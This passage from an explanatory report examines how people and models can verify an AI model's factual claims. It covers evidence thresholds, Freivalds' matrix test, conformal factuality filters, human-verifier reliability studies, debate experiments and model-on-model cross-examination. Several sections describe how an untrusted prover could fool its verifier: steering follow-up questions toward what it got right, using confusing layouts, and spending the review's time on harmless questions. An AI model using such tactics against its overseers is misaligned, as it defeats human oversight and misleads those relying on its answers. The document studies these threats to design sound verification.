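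The model must finish the schedule before the requirements to be checked are drawn, or it could get just those requirements right. Someone else must write the list of requirements, because the model could leave out the one about Lee. The schedule must also stay fixed during the review, or the model could move the panel to 10:30 as soon as the organiser asked about it. That change might improve the schedule, but the new schedule is a new claim and needs a new review.

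The model's answers contribute nothing to soundness here. They only save the organiser the trouble of finding the entries.

### Adding up the evidence

The verifier combines many weak checks by tracking an evidence value, which starts at 1. It multiplies the value by 1/q after each pass. After a failure, it sets the value to zero and rejects the claim. It accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

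If every check has the same q, the value after n passes is (1/q)^n. With q = 1/2, each pass doubles the value, so five passes are enough. With q = 0.99, each pass adds about 1%, so the organiser needs 299 passes. For long lists, the number is roughly 3J, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

If all checks were equally strong, the verifier could count passes. The evidence value also works when checks differ in strength and when the verifier chooses each check based on earlier results. Each pass multiplies the evidence value by that check's value of 1/q, provided the verifier chose q before asking the question.

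### Why a false claim rarely reaches the threshold

When q is constant, the argument from the two graphs is enough. A false claim survives n checks with probability at most q^n, and the verifier accepts only when q^n is at most δ. The proof takes a little more work when the prover adapts its answers, the verifier varies the checks, and nobody knows in advance how long the conversation will last. Zhang and colleagues argue as follows.

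1. Suppose that the claim is false and that the evidence value is currently M. The verifier chooses the next check, which has a false-pass bound q.
2. The check passes with some probability p, which is at most q. The value then becomes M/q. Otherwise it becomes zero. Its average after the round is p × M/q + (1 − p) × 0, which is at most M.
3. This is true after every possible conversation, so the value never rises on average. Since it started at 1, its average after any number of rounds is at most 1.
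4. Let the verifier stop as soon as the value reaches 1/δ, and leave it there. A value that stays put does not rise either, so the average is still at most 1.
5. Let r be the probability that the value ever reaches 1/δ. The runs in which it does so contribute at least r × 1/δ to the average, and the other runs cannot cancel this out because the value is never negative. So r/δ is at most 1, and r is at most δ.

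The last two steps are a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. A prover with a false claim is like a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. The gambler's chance of ever holding £20 is at most one in twenty, however they choose the games and decide when to leave.

The verifier may therefore look at the evidence value after every round and stop at any time. The guarantee still holds if an organiser gives up after 50 rounds, as long as giving up means rejecting the claim. Many ordinary statistical tests lack this property because they fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate.

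An evidence value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are true. At δ = 0.05, the verifier may accept up to about 50 of the 990 false claims on average, so most of the claims it accepts could be false.

The limit also applies to each review separately. If a model responds to every rejection with a new false answer, each answer has up to a 5% chance of being accepted. Over 20 independent reviews, the chance that at least one false answer is accepted could be as high as 64%. A verifier who expects up to 20 attempts can set δ to 0.0025 for each, which keeps the total chance below 5% but raises the threshold from 20 to 400.

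### A biography of 40 claims

Suppose a longer biography of Nora Veltmann splits into 40 atomic claims, the record covers all of them, and the model claims they are all true. If exactly one is false, a random draw misses it with probability 39/40, so q = 0.975. At δ = 0.05 the verifier needs 119 passes. It would do better to check each claim once, which takes 40 checks and leaves no doubt.

The waste comes partly from drawing the same claims again and again. In 119 draws the verifier sees about 38 different claims on average. It would be more sensible to cross off each claim after checking it. The second draw is then from 39 claims, the third from 38, and so on, and the false-pass bounds are 39/40, 38/39, 37/38 and so on. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied, which leaves an evidence value after n passes of

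40/(40 − n)

This reaches 20 at n = 38. Even the efficient version has to check 38 of the 40 claims, because an error in a single claim is equally likely to be in any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier has to check 95% of the claims.

Sampling becomes worthwhile when the claim allows some errors. Suppose the model claims only that at most 10% of the atomic claims in the biography are false. If more than 10% are false, each random draw finds a false one with probability above 0.1. Each draw therefore passes with probability below 0.9, and the chance that 29 draws all pass is below 5%. The number of draws needed does not depend on the length of the text, so it is the same for a biography with 40 claims and an encyclopedia with four million.

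Requiring all 29 draws to pass also rejects many acceptable texts. A biography with one false claim out of 40 is well within the 10% limit, but it passes all 29 draws only 48% of the time. A more forgiving rule would lower the evidence value after a failure instead of setting it to zero. For example, the verifier could multiply the value by 0.975/0.9 after a pass and by 0.025/0.1 after a failure. If 10% or more of the claims are false, the value still doesn't rise on average, so the proof works as before. A text then needs 38 passes if the verifier finds no errors, plus about 17 more for each error found. This saves a lot of checking for a text with 4,000 claims, but with only 40 it is easier to check them all.

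The version of the claim that matters depends on the user. Someone choosing between two encyclopedias may be content with a limit on the share of errors. A patient reading a list of 40 drug interactions probably isn't, because a single wrong entry may be the one that applies to them.

### When one error shows up everywhere

Some calculations allow much stronger checks. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the classic example in 1977, and Zhang and colleagues use it as a case in which their protocol works well. The prover claims that multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, gives a third, C. The verifier's task is to test this without doing the multiplication.

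Matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover's claimed product, C, is correct except that it has 51 instead of 50. To check C, the verifier picks a list t with a random zero or one for each column of C, and calculates Ct by adding the columns for which t has a one. The verifier calculates Bt in the same way, then multiplies A by the result. If C were correct, A(Bt) and Ct would have to be equal.

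| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Two of the four choices of t expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the choices expose an error. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every digit of t is fixed except the one for that entry's column. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Bt) and Ct in the entry's row by the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both digits, so at least one of them exposes the error. The false-pass bound is 1/2, and five passes bring the evidence value to 32, above the threshold of 20.

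The advantage of Freivalds' test grows with the size of the matrices. The product of two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns has a million entries, and computing it by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' test takes at most about three million. If a single entry were wrong and the verifier checked entries at random, as with the biography, it would need about three million passed checks to reach the threshold, while Freivalds' test would still need only five passed rounds. The verifier can also run the test on a product it has already received, without exchanging further messages with whoever supplied it.

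Applying the same method to the biography would save no work, because there is no known way to calculate the correct sum for ordinary facts without looking them up. Suppose each of the 40 facts is turned into a number and the verifier adds up a random half of them. A single false fact would make the sum wrong about half the time, but to detect this the verifier needs the correct sum, so someone must look up the 20 or so correct facts that go into it. Comparing those 20 facts directly with the biography would also have a 50% chance of finding the error. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because A and B determine the right answer, and the verifier can compute A(Bt) without computing AB, whereas Veltmann's date of birth and the name of her school do not determine where she lived in 1956.

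Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe the same obstacle in general terms in *How to Avoid Debate*. They treat an outside source of facts as an oracle, like the judgements that Koomullil's certificates rely on without proof. If the result depends on every answer being right, and the answers have no structure linking them, the verifier has to check them all. They also describe an exception, in which a database is rewritten as a polynomial so that two databases that differ in one entry give different values at almost every point. A verifier who can ask for the true value at a random point may then need only one query. However, someone has to provide those values, and archives and encyclopedias do not ordinarily publish their contents in this form.

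### Follow-up questions

Choosing claims to check at random is unlike how a person would normally ask questions. A person who reads that Veltmann moved to Canada in the year she quarrelled with the council will want to ask about the quarrel, and may well find an error by doing so. If a follow-up question exposes a false claim, the verifier can reject the biography at once.

A good answer to a follow-up question does not by itself count as evidence, because the prover's earlier answers influence what the verifier asks next. A clever prover can keep the conversation on the parts it got right. If the false claim concerns the bridge, an interesting account of the quarrel may lead to ten more questions about it. The prover would answer them all correctly, and the verifier would have no chance of finding the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the evidence value unchanged after questions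 that only ask for clarification, although these still take the verifier's time.

They also show how to mix the two kinds of question. Before each round the verifier fixes a probability λ of making a random draw from the complete list. Otherwise the verifier asks whatever the conversation suggests and checks the answer. If a random draw catches a false claim with a probability of at least ρ, the false-pass bound for the round is

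q = 1 − λρ

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follow-up questions never catch anything. The verifier can lower λ if the conversation becomes interesting, but each pass is then weaker evidence for the claim.

For the biography, ρ is 1/40. If the verifier tosses a coin to choose between a random draw and a follow-up question, λ is 1/2, q is 0.9875, and acceptance takes 239 passes instead of 119. About 120 of these will be random draws, almost the same number as before. The follow-up questions add nothing to the guarantee and help only when they happen to catch an error early. The verifier could count them toward the guarantee only with a separate proof that they catch false claims at a known rate.

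### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal methods, which come from statistics, are the main alternative for quantifying the reliability of a model's factual claims. Their guarantee comes from a set of labelled examples instead of the structure of the claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to long answers. Its method splits an answer into atomic claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a threshold. One scoring method asks GPT-4 the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers repeat the claim.

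The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of questions for which people have marked each claim in the model's answer as true or false. Suppose the set has 50 questions and the user wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claim. For each question, the method finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim from the answer. It then sorts the 50 thresholds from low to high and uses the 41st. If a new question is of the same kind as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any of the 51 possible ranks. The chance that the 41st threshold is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

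In tests, the method raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%, but it removed about half the claims. Unlike random checks, it needs a record only for the calibration questions, so once the threshold is set, it can filter claims that nobody has looked up.

In exchange, the guarantee is much weaker than soundness because it covers only the average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure people. If 2% of the filtered answers about famous people contain an error and 80% of those about obscure people do, the overall error rate is 9.8%. This satisfies a guarantee of at most 10%, but the method is nearly useless to anyone who asks about an obscure person.

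Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5 write 8,516 short biographies and grouped them by how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. Their method can hold the rate steady across groups chosen in advance, because it deletes more claims about little-known people. But they note that no method of this kind can guarantee the rate for every individual case without strong assumptions or empty answers, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes the same point. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt, which made error rates more even across different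 kinds of question, but its proven guarantee still covers only the average.

A strict guarantee can also remove most of an answer. Cherian and colleagues give the example of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Requiring a 90% chance of no false claims removed almost all of it, while requiring a 63% chance allowed almost all of it to stay.

The guarantee also depends on new questions and answers resembling the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by calibrating on text by GPT-4 and then filtering text by a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Putting the same proportion of false claims into the calibration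 set restored the guarantee, but many more answers were left empty, and an empty answer counts as error-free.

This is a serious weakness against an untrusted prover, which need not make the same kinds of mistake as the model in the calibration set. Random draws from a complete list avoid the weakness, but a verifier can use them only when both the list and a record exist.

Calibration cannot make up for a poor score either. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The detectors compare an answer with its source documents and flag it if the two differ too much. Sinha calibrated them to catch 95% of hallucinations. On artificial hallucinations, made by swapping answers between questions, his main detector flagged no correct answers. On errors written by ChatGPT, from a collection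 called HaluEval, it caught about 95% as intended but also flagged every correct answer. On two other collections, it flagged 88% and 50% of the correct texts, though the 50% figure is based on fewer than 20 of them.

"Veltmann was 34" and "Veltmann was 36" have almost the same embedding. A detector can always meet a target for catching hallucinations by flagging everything, so the guarantee held on HaluEval but was useless.

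Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to judge whether the HaluEval answers were faithful to their sources. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged just 7% of the correct answers. The embedding detector would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers if set to catch the same share of hallucinations, so the language model was clearly the better judge. However, Sinha had not calibrated the language model, and its results came with no guarantee.

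## Verifiers who make mistakes and run out of time

The acceptance rule for the conference schedule works if the organiser never misreads a timetable and has time for every check. Real verifiers make mistakes and run out of time. Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, dealt with this by assuming that the human user is an "Effective Verifier", someone who can confirm valid answers and identify errors before reaching a fatigue limit of T rounds.

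Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) restate two guarantees in *Trust but Verify*. As before, a false claim survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. If p is the chance that the verifier responds to a round with another challenge, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − p^T. With p = 1/2 and ten rounds, this lower bound is about 99.9%.

Under these formulas, both errors shrink as the conversation gets longer, so fatigue is the only reason to stop. The formulas assume that rounds are independent and that a true claim fails only if the verifier is still asking for more when the rounds run out. They ignore the possibility that a verifier misreads a correct answer and rejects the claim. Every extra round adds another chance for that mistake.

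### Bad answers and botched checks

In their 2026 protocol, Zhang and colleagues replace the Effective Verifier's perfect judgement with two numbers:

- Response reliability, a, is a lower bound on the probability that an honest prover answers adequately. An adequate answer to a question about a true claim is truthful and contains enough for a correctly executed check to pass.
- Execution reliability, c, is a lower bound on the probability that the verifier carries out the check correctly, whatever the prover has just said.

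Suppose the schedule has no conflicts. The response fails if the language model cites the wrong entry for Lee's panel, and the execution fails if the model cites the right entry but the organiser reads 10:45 as 10:15.

Execution errors weaken soundness. A false claim is sure to fail a check if the verifier executes the check correctly, which has probability at least c, and the correctly executed check exposes the falsehood, which has probability at least 1 − q. The false claim therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and the false-pass bound rises from q to

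1 − c(1 − q)

This allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes. The verifier uses the new bound in place of q when updating the evidence value, and the soundness proof still holds. For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If c is 0.9, the bound becomes 0.55, and five passes bring the evidence value to 19.9, just below the threshold of 20, so the verifier needs a sixth.

The completeness bound takes three steps:

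1. Suppose the claim is true and the prover is honest. Whatever happened earlier, the next answer is adequate with probability at least a.
2. Given an adequate answer, the verifier executes the check correctly with probability at least c. Both things happen with probability at least a × c, and the check then passes.
3. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, the claim is accepted whenever all K rounds go right. The probability of this is at least the product of a × c over the K rounds, or (ac)^K if the two numbers stay the same.

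The rounds don't have to be independent, because a and c are bounds that hold after every possible conversation. With a = 0.99 and c = 0.98, a true claim has at least a 74% chance of passing all ten rounds. The real chance may be higher, since the bound assumes every mistake makes the claim fail, and some botched checks will pass anyway.

Only completeness requires an honest prover. A prover defending a false claim may answer in any way, and q already accounts for its best strategy, so a doesn't appear in the soundness bound. But no procedure can force a prover to defend a true claim well. The verifier will reject even a perfect schedule if the prover sends the wrong records. We therefore can't guarantee anything about true claims without knowing how reliably the particular language model answers.

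Completeness and soundness both depend on how reliably the verifier carries out the checks, and for soundness the verifier must be reliable even against a hostile prover. Such a prover might send accurate records in a layout that is easy to misread, so a verifier who checks plain tables correctly 99% of the time may not have c = 0.99 against that prover.

### How long a review can be

Adding checks makes a review more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. The target for false acceptance, δ, therefore sets a minimum length for the review, and the target for false rejection, γ, sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the range between them the effective region.

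In the example, q is 0.20, δ is 0.10 and γ is 0.20. The prover always answers adequately. The verifier's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round as the verifier tires. The review has a fixed length, and the verifier accepts only if every check passes.

| Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | Meets both targets? |
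|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | Yes |
| 11 | Below 0.00001% | 80.1% | Yes |
| 12 | Below 0.00001% | 78.0% | No |

Any length from 2 to 11 works. A verifier who stops as soon as the evidence value reaches the threshold stops after two checks, which is also best for true claims.

The range is this wide because each check is strong. Checks on the conference schedule are weaker, since a random draw from its 100 requirements exposes a single conflict only 1% of the time. If the organiser executes checks correctly 90% of the time, the false-pass bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and reaching the threshold for δ = 0.05 takes 332 passed checks. With a round budget of 20, passing every check raises the evidence value to only about 1.2. The protocol then rejects every schedule, including those without conflicts, which makes it sound but useless.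 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software show the user whether a rejection came from a failed check or from running out of rounds.

Allowing the organiser more passes would not help much. Mistakes raise the number of passes needed only from 299 to 332, but the guaranteed chance of getting through 332 checks without an error is 0.9^332, less than one in a thousand trillion. To accept a conflict-free schedule at least 80% of the time, the organiser could get no more than about one check in 1,300 wrong, even if the language model's answers were perfect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the review needs 1,663 passes if about four rounds in five go to follow-up questions.

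The verifier could repeat any check that fails and reject the claim only if it fails both times. For Freivalds' test with c = 0.9, if errors on the two attempts are independent, a true claim then survives a round with probability at least 0.99 instead of 0.9. A false claim survives with probability at most 1 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.595 instead of 0.55. Six rounds still keep false acceptance below 5%, while the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises from 53% to 94%. The errors may not be independent, because a confusing table can mislead the same person twice, so a second person or a program would be a better choice for the repeat. Repeating failed checks isn't enough for the schedule, because the required number of passes grows to 369 and a true claim survives them all with a guaranteed probability of only about 2%.

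### Many small checks or one big one

Each round brings a new chance of error, but a single check of the whole claim can be hard for a person to carry out, even if it is exact in principle. With q = 0, the false-pass bound for a full check is 1 − c, so it depends entirely on the verifier doing that one check correctly. Small checks are weaker individually, but their bounds multiply across rounds.

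To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues model execution reliability as

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ/r(ξ))

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the verifier's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, or how much the verifier has to read and keep in mind. f rises with effort and expertise. r rises with expertise, so a given load impairs an expert less. Splitting a fixed amount of effort among more checks leaves less for each, so it helps only if the load of each check falls far enough.

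The example is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, and both reviews take the same total effort.

| Review | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 0.033 | 0.911 |

The five small checks meet both targets, but the full check misses the first. Five is the only number of small checks that meets both, because four would accept too many false products and six would reject too many true ones.

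Zhang and colleagues assumed all the reliability figures behind this comparison and did not time or test anyone multiplying matrices. They assigned the full multiplication a load of 0.20 and the small checks loads between 0.010 and 0.014, which makes the verifier about 94% reliable on the first and 99% on the others. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, its bounds would be 0.034 and 0.966, so it would meet both targets and accept more true claims than the five small checks. The example shows that splitting a review can help, but whether it does depends on how reliably people carry out real checks.

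### People who check with a model's help

Nobody has tested the protocol on people. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge claims or answers with different kinds of assistance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. The table shows how often each group was right when ChatGPT's own verdict on the claim was right and when it was wrong.

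| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But ChatGPT's verdict was right only 78% of the time, and when it was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who resisted a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself, and a capable prover can't be relied on to make that mistake.

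Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve this. People given both took as long as people given only the passages, but were right less often when ChatGPT was wrong (43% against 54%). Showing people arguments for both sides made them trust wrong verdicts less, but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found a similar pattern. Participants moved towards a language model's guess. Seeing arguments for both possible answers did not make them more accurate overall, although it seemed to help when the guess was wrong.

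Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, with a newer model and a task closer to checking a claim against a reference record. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation.

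The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did in the share of answers they accepted. Those two figures give a rough estimate of how many wrong answers each group accepted (failures of soundness) and how many right answers it accepted (completeness).

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
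| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 26% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 19% | 84% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 60% | 98% |

The explanation saved 20 seconds but more than doubled the share of errors that got through, an effect that the five-percentage-point drop in accuracy understates. Part of this increase may be due to the instructions. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants might have been more sceptical if they had known that the model was arguing for the answer. The danger is still realistic, because users of commercial systems seldom know how a model came to write its explanation.

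Even with the full article, people accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, so their execution reliability on false claims was around 74%, far from the 99% in the matrix example. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the answers were lists or summaries, and checking those is harder than comparing two times in a schedule. The type of help made no difference to accuracy on short answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with an explanation. This analysis was exploratory, but its result fits the idea that people are harder to mislead when claims are split into small parts.

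Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model scored 72.5%. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so readers could check the explanation against the question. To check an explanation of a claim about Veltmann's birthday, a reader would need the archive.

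### Whether people look at the evidence

A record only helps verifiers who open it. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely looked at the supporting information, so their figures describe fairly diligent people. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let participants choose whether to look at the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict, how certain the system was, and in some cases an explanation. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

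According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The difference suggests that people check evidence much more often when it is close at hand, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Participants looked at the evidence less often when they had an explanation, and those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations. People may therefore check a prover less once they trust it.

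Presentation also affects how well people check what they do look at. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students judge step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw the same steps as a diagram, with the quantities in matching colours and buttons to move between steps. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with text and 85.6% with the diagram. They traced 66.1% of errors to the right step with text and 85.2% with the diagram.

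The first pair of figures is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong and a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also shows little about how often people reject correct reasoning. Finding the faulty step is a better test, because students can't do it just by assuming that every solution is wrong, and the diagram made a large difference on that test. In the protocol's terms, a better layout raises c without changing the claim, the evidence or the person.

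### Judges who see one step each

If small checks are easier, each could go to a different person so that nobody tires. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with claims about film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

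The 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, had about four steps each. On average, between seven and eight judges rated each step. With the best settings for combining their ratings, the procedure was fairly sound, accepting only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones (42%). To accept 42% of four-step arguments, a procedure has to pass each step about 81% of the time, so a procedure that is moderately reliable on each step can still reject most true claims, even when the arguments are short.

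The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, the procedure accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment doesn't establish an error rate, because it used so few arguments and its results depend so much on the settings, but its failures are informative.

Under the second choice, 12 true claims failed, and in 8 of them a mistake by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially. The evidence in those 8 cases was inadequate, so even a perfect judge might have rejected it. Most of the false claims that passed did so because judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, or because a single step was too complicated.

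Some errors were hard to see in any single step. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and the rebuttals could contain only short quotations. A judge could carry out this check carefully and still accept the claim. The fault lies in q rather than c, because no one had shown that a false claim must fail at least one step. An argument that the prover builds from selected quotations lacks this property, which the schedule has because any conflict breaks a requirement on the list.

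### What a trial with people would have to measure

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that gives the same claims and records to three groups. The first reviews each claim as a whole. The second carries out small checks with all the evidence provided in advance. The third carries out the same checks but has to ask the language model for the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting the review helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the conversation with the model adds anything. All groups need the same tools and the same total time, including the time spent choosing questions and finding evidence, because otherwise a group might do better just by working longer.

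The study would mainly measure how the rates of false acceptance and false rejection change as the number of rounds grows. The researchers would need many true claims and many false ones, unlike the mixture of nine wrong solutions to one right one. They would also have to record each check, because the final verdict doesn't show why a true claim was rejected. A better model might help if the language model cited the wrong entry, but if the person misread the right entry, the remedy is a better layout or a comparison tool. Recording when each mistake happened would show how quickly people become less reliable as they tire.

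Estimating c is harder than measuring average accuracy because c has to bound the error rate against every prover. To conclude with 95% confidence that people make mistakes in fewer than 1% of checks, researchers would have to observe 299 checks without a mistake. Even then, the result would be an average over the people, claims and answers in the trial. A trial could come closer to a bound by including provers that try to confuse the verifier with long answers, misleading layouts and harmless questions that use up the time, but it couldn't include every such strategy.

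## One language model questioning another

A second language model can replace the human verifier and question hundreds of answers at little cost, without getting tired. The models in this section received instructions for their roles but no special training. The verifier has neither of the two things that made the conference-schedule protocol sound, a reference record and a check with a known false-pass bound. Experiments therefore have to show whether answers that pass the questioning are more often right.

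In an undated blog post, Chitra and Prior, of the firm Gauntlet, proposed using interactive proofs to test whether language models have knowledge, at least as judged by other models. They compared the verifier to a Socratic teacher, who questions a student and is satisfied after enough correct answers.

### Cross-examination

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, built a working procedure modelled on the cross-examination of a witness. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". Another model, the examiner, then questions it in three stages:

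1. The examiner writes questions about the claim, for example whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and the examinee answers them.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In this example, the examinee answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, which contradicted its own claim, so the examiner rejected the claim. The method assumes that a model will often contradict its own false claims when asked about the same thing in another way. The examiner checks a claim only against the examinee's other answers, without consulting any documents. The same model can act as both examiner and examinee.

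On four collections of short factual questions, the examiner caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. The models were GPT-3, LLaMA and the ChatGPT of the time, so these results are now of historical interest. ChatGPT's claims were right 46% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection.

The 80% precision reported by Cohen and colleagues is the share of rejected claims that are false, but a user mostly cares about the accepted claims. Suppose a model makes 500 true and 500 false claims, and the examiner rejects exactly 70% of the false ones with exactly 80% precision. It rejects 350 false claims and about 88 true ones. It accepts the other 150 false claims and about 412 true ones, so about 27% of the claims it accepts are false.

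### How Prover-Verifier Deliberation works

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster's Prover-Verifier Deliberation, from May 2026, is closer in form to an interactive proof. Its purpose is to decide which answers to report, not to improve them. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. The prover chooses an option, explains its choice, and lists three to five sub-claims that a reader could check separately.
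2. The verifier, which has no answer key, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim. It may also admit a mistake and switch to another option.
4. The exchange continues until the verifier accepts or rejects, or until the round budget runs out, which counts as a rejection.
5. If the verifier accepts and the prover never switched, the result is an unrevised acceptance ("Accept + No Change", or ANC, in the papers), and the system reports the answer. Otherwise it withholds the answer or passes the question to a stronger model or a person.

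If an answer changes before the verifier accepts it, it doesn't qualify because it is a new claim.

In one example, the question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus. The prover, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly chose the option that involves sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's genetic material, which is RNA. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before it can be sequenced. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but replied that direct reading is not the standard, validated method for designing diagnostic kits, and Haiku accepted the reply.

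The challenge exposed a real overstatement. But neither model looked up the standard method, so Haiku relied on Sonnet's statement about clinical practice, and a false statement might have sounded just as convincing.

Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees do not carry over. The verifier's challenges have no proven probability of exposing a false claim. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover defends the answer it judges best, and they try to infer from their results whether a language model meets the Effective Verifier assumption on a given set of questions.

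The verifier worked from one of two sets of instructions. The standard set allows it to accept immediately, while the "challenge-first" set makes challenging the default and requires at least one challenge before it accepts.

### Results on graduate-level science questions

The table shows the May paper's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Coverage is the share of questions that ended in unrevised acceptance, and precision is the share of those questions that the prover answered correctly. The gap is precision minus the prover's accuracy on the remaining questions. If the gap is near zero, the verifier's acceptance gives almost no information about whether an answer is right.

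| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on the rest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | +32.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, challenge-first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | +29.1 |
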